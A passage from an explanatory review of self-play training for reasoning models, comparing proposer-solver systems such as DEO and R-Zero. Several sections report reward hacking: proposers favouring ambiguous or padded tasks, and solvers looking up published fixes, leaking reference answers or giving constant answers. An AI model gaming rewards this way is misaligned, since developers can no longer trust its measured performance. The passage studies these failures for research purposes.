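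where r is the proposer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, for example, a task with a reward of 1 becomes about seven times as likely relative to a task with a reward of 0. Ideal training only reweights the tasks the proposer could already write, so choosing among the outputs of a frozen model should have a similar effect.

Their system, DEO, has a frozen model write 2,000 mathematics questions per round and then rewrite each one up to five times. The solver answers each version several times, and the system scores it by how evenly the answers split, much as R-Zero does. A rewrite replaces the current version with probability

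min(1, e^((r′ − r)/β))

where r′ is the score of the rewrite and r that of the current version. Rewrites with a higher score always replace the current version, and those with a lower score sometimes do. This only approximates the ideal distribution, because it leaves out a correction for how likely the model is to produce each rewrite.

Deng and colleagues compared DEO with R-Zero and with a version that trained on the frozen model's questions without rewriting them. The table gives the average on seven mathematics tests after three rounds:

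| Model | Before training | Frozen proposer, no rewriting | R-Zero | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker, 3 billion parameters | 23.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 44.1 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

Training on questions from a frozen proposer produced nearly 90% of R-Zero's gain for both Qwen3 models, and more than R-Zero's gain for OctoThinker. DEO did slightly better than R-Zero and took 52% to 61% less time. The small differences are uncertain because two of the seven tests have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by about half a point. Training the proposer mattered more in Huang and colleagues' own experiments with R-Zero, where it added about 4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model.

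DEO still selects for flaws. An ambiguous rewrite can replace a clear question because it splits the solver's answers, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty can come from badly posed tasks. But the frozen model starts each round with new questions and learns nothing from earlier rounds, so it can't learn to write more of the flaws that scored well.

It also lets developers use a proposer they can't train. When Deng and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the questions for the 4-billion-parameter solver, the average score rose from 47.6 to 49.6. Almost all of the increase came from four more correct answers on one of the 30-question tests. Among the other tests, some scores rose and others fell.

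### Changing the reward, and a small reproduction

If training the proposer adds little, a better reward might help. Chae, Alam and Rastogi tested this in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), using *Absolute Zero* with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They replaced its reward for low solve rates with R-Zero's, which peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. A reward of the same shape had done better than *Absolute Zero*'s in the SPICE experiments, where the proposer wrote questions from documents. A reward that works in one system may therefore not work in another, though a difference of 2% could also be noise. Chae and colleagues conclude that R-Zero's gains probably come from other parts of its design.

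They also call the proposer the critical component for improvement, but their evidence is indirect. They sampled 800 questions from different stages of training and found that later ones were harder. The proposer is rewarded for increasing difficulty, and difficulty would also rise if it were padding its tasks. When they compared training with a frozen proposer, they measured the variety of the model's outputs, not accuracy. The outputs stayed more varied when the proposer was frozen, possibly because training both roles puts more pressure on the shared network.

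Another of their tests measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Self-play raised this rate for small k. For large k the original model did better, though not by a statistically significant margin. This pattern suggests that self-play mostly made the solver more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. A developer who wants the solver to handle problems it couldn't solve before should therefore also test with many attempts per problem.

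A small reproduction of *Absolute Zero* shows how easy it is to credit a proposer with improvement it didn't cause. In a five-day project described on the forum LessWrong, Wingard and two teammates trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a single type of problem, finding inverses in modular arithmetic. Accuracy on problems kept out of training rose by about 10 points. But the proposer's reward stayed negative until around step 180 because it kept getting the format wrong, and each time it did, the system gave the solver a problem prepared in advance. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the prepared problems, and accuracy dropped once the proposer learned the format.

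Wingard suggests that learning to format proposals may have temporarily disrupted the solver, and that it might have recovered in a longer run. Wingard also notes that Qwen models, a family of open models from Alibaba, can improve even when their training rewards are spurious. Most of the comparisons above used Qwen models, so improvement over the starting model is weak evidence that the tasks were good. A run that rewards correct answers no more than wrong ones would show how much of the gain doesn't depend on rewarding correctness.

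### Why short runs can hide the problem

A coding run that ends without signs of gaming may have ended too early, because a proposer needs time to find an exploit and reinforce it. *CompassPlay*'s solver-only run generated 192 proposals per step. With eight attempts at each to measure its difficulty, 200 steps would produce roughly 350,000 proposals and attempts combined. In the theorem-proving experiment by Bailey and colleagues, the proposer collapsed only after about 4 million outputs.

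The DiagEvo experiments went on for seven rounds, long enough to see the gains reverse. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics average:

| Round | Full system | Without records of past failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 69.5, its highest score |
| 5 | 72.3, its highest score | 69.0 |
| 6 | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| 7 | 71.4 | 68.0 |

A three-round experiment would have ended when the simpler version was at its peak. Deng and colleagues compared DEO with R-Zero after three rounds, so their results can't show which would maintain its performance longer.

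Choosing the best checkpoint can hide a decline even in a long run. Wei, Ding and colleagues used 600 questions with known answers to pick the checkpoint for each run, so their main comparisons give 69.5 for the simpler version, which ended at 68.0. This is a sensible way to choose a model to use, but a developer testing the loop should also report the final score. *The Frontier Must Grow* points out that an average over several runs can also mislead, because it can keep rising as different runs improve at different times, even if no single run keeps improving. Its researchers therefore repeated their training in four separate lines and judged each on its own.

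### Evidence from larger models

The published evidence on whether training a proposer helps comes mainly from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Self-play SWE-RL used a model with 32 billion parameters, which is still small compared with the leading models.

Large developers train on tasks written by models. The larger of the two models in *MiMo-V2.6* has about a trillion parameters, and Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on its reinforcement learning. Agents wrote many of its coding tasks and tests, and built simulated workplaces with documents, databases and software. But the report doesn't describe a proposer that earns reward when the solver struggles. Without such a reward, the agents writing the tasks have nothing to game. Filtering can still raise the share of flawed tasks, because the system drops tasks the solver always or never completes.

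Most of Xiaomi's precautions target the solver instead. In early experiments, the solver often looked up published fixes for the bugs it was supposed to repair. The researchers cut off network access, removed leftover traces of the solutions and had a "hack agent" search for other shortcuts. The agent found many that the researchers had not seen during training. They repeated the process until the agent could find none in any environment.

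In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments. Their automatic curriculum uses a method from the earlier research on games to choose which existing tasks to practise, and doesn't train a model to write new ones. The reward hacks they list include leaked reference answers, lookup tables and constant answers, which are again exploits by the solver.

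Neither report can show how a large model would behave if its reward depended on the solver's failures. A large model would probably write fewer broken tasks by accident, but it might also find exploits, such as the hashed test, that small models are unlikely to discover.
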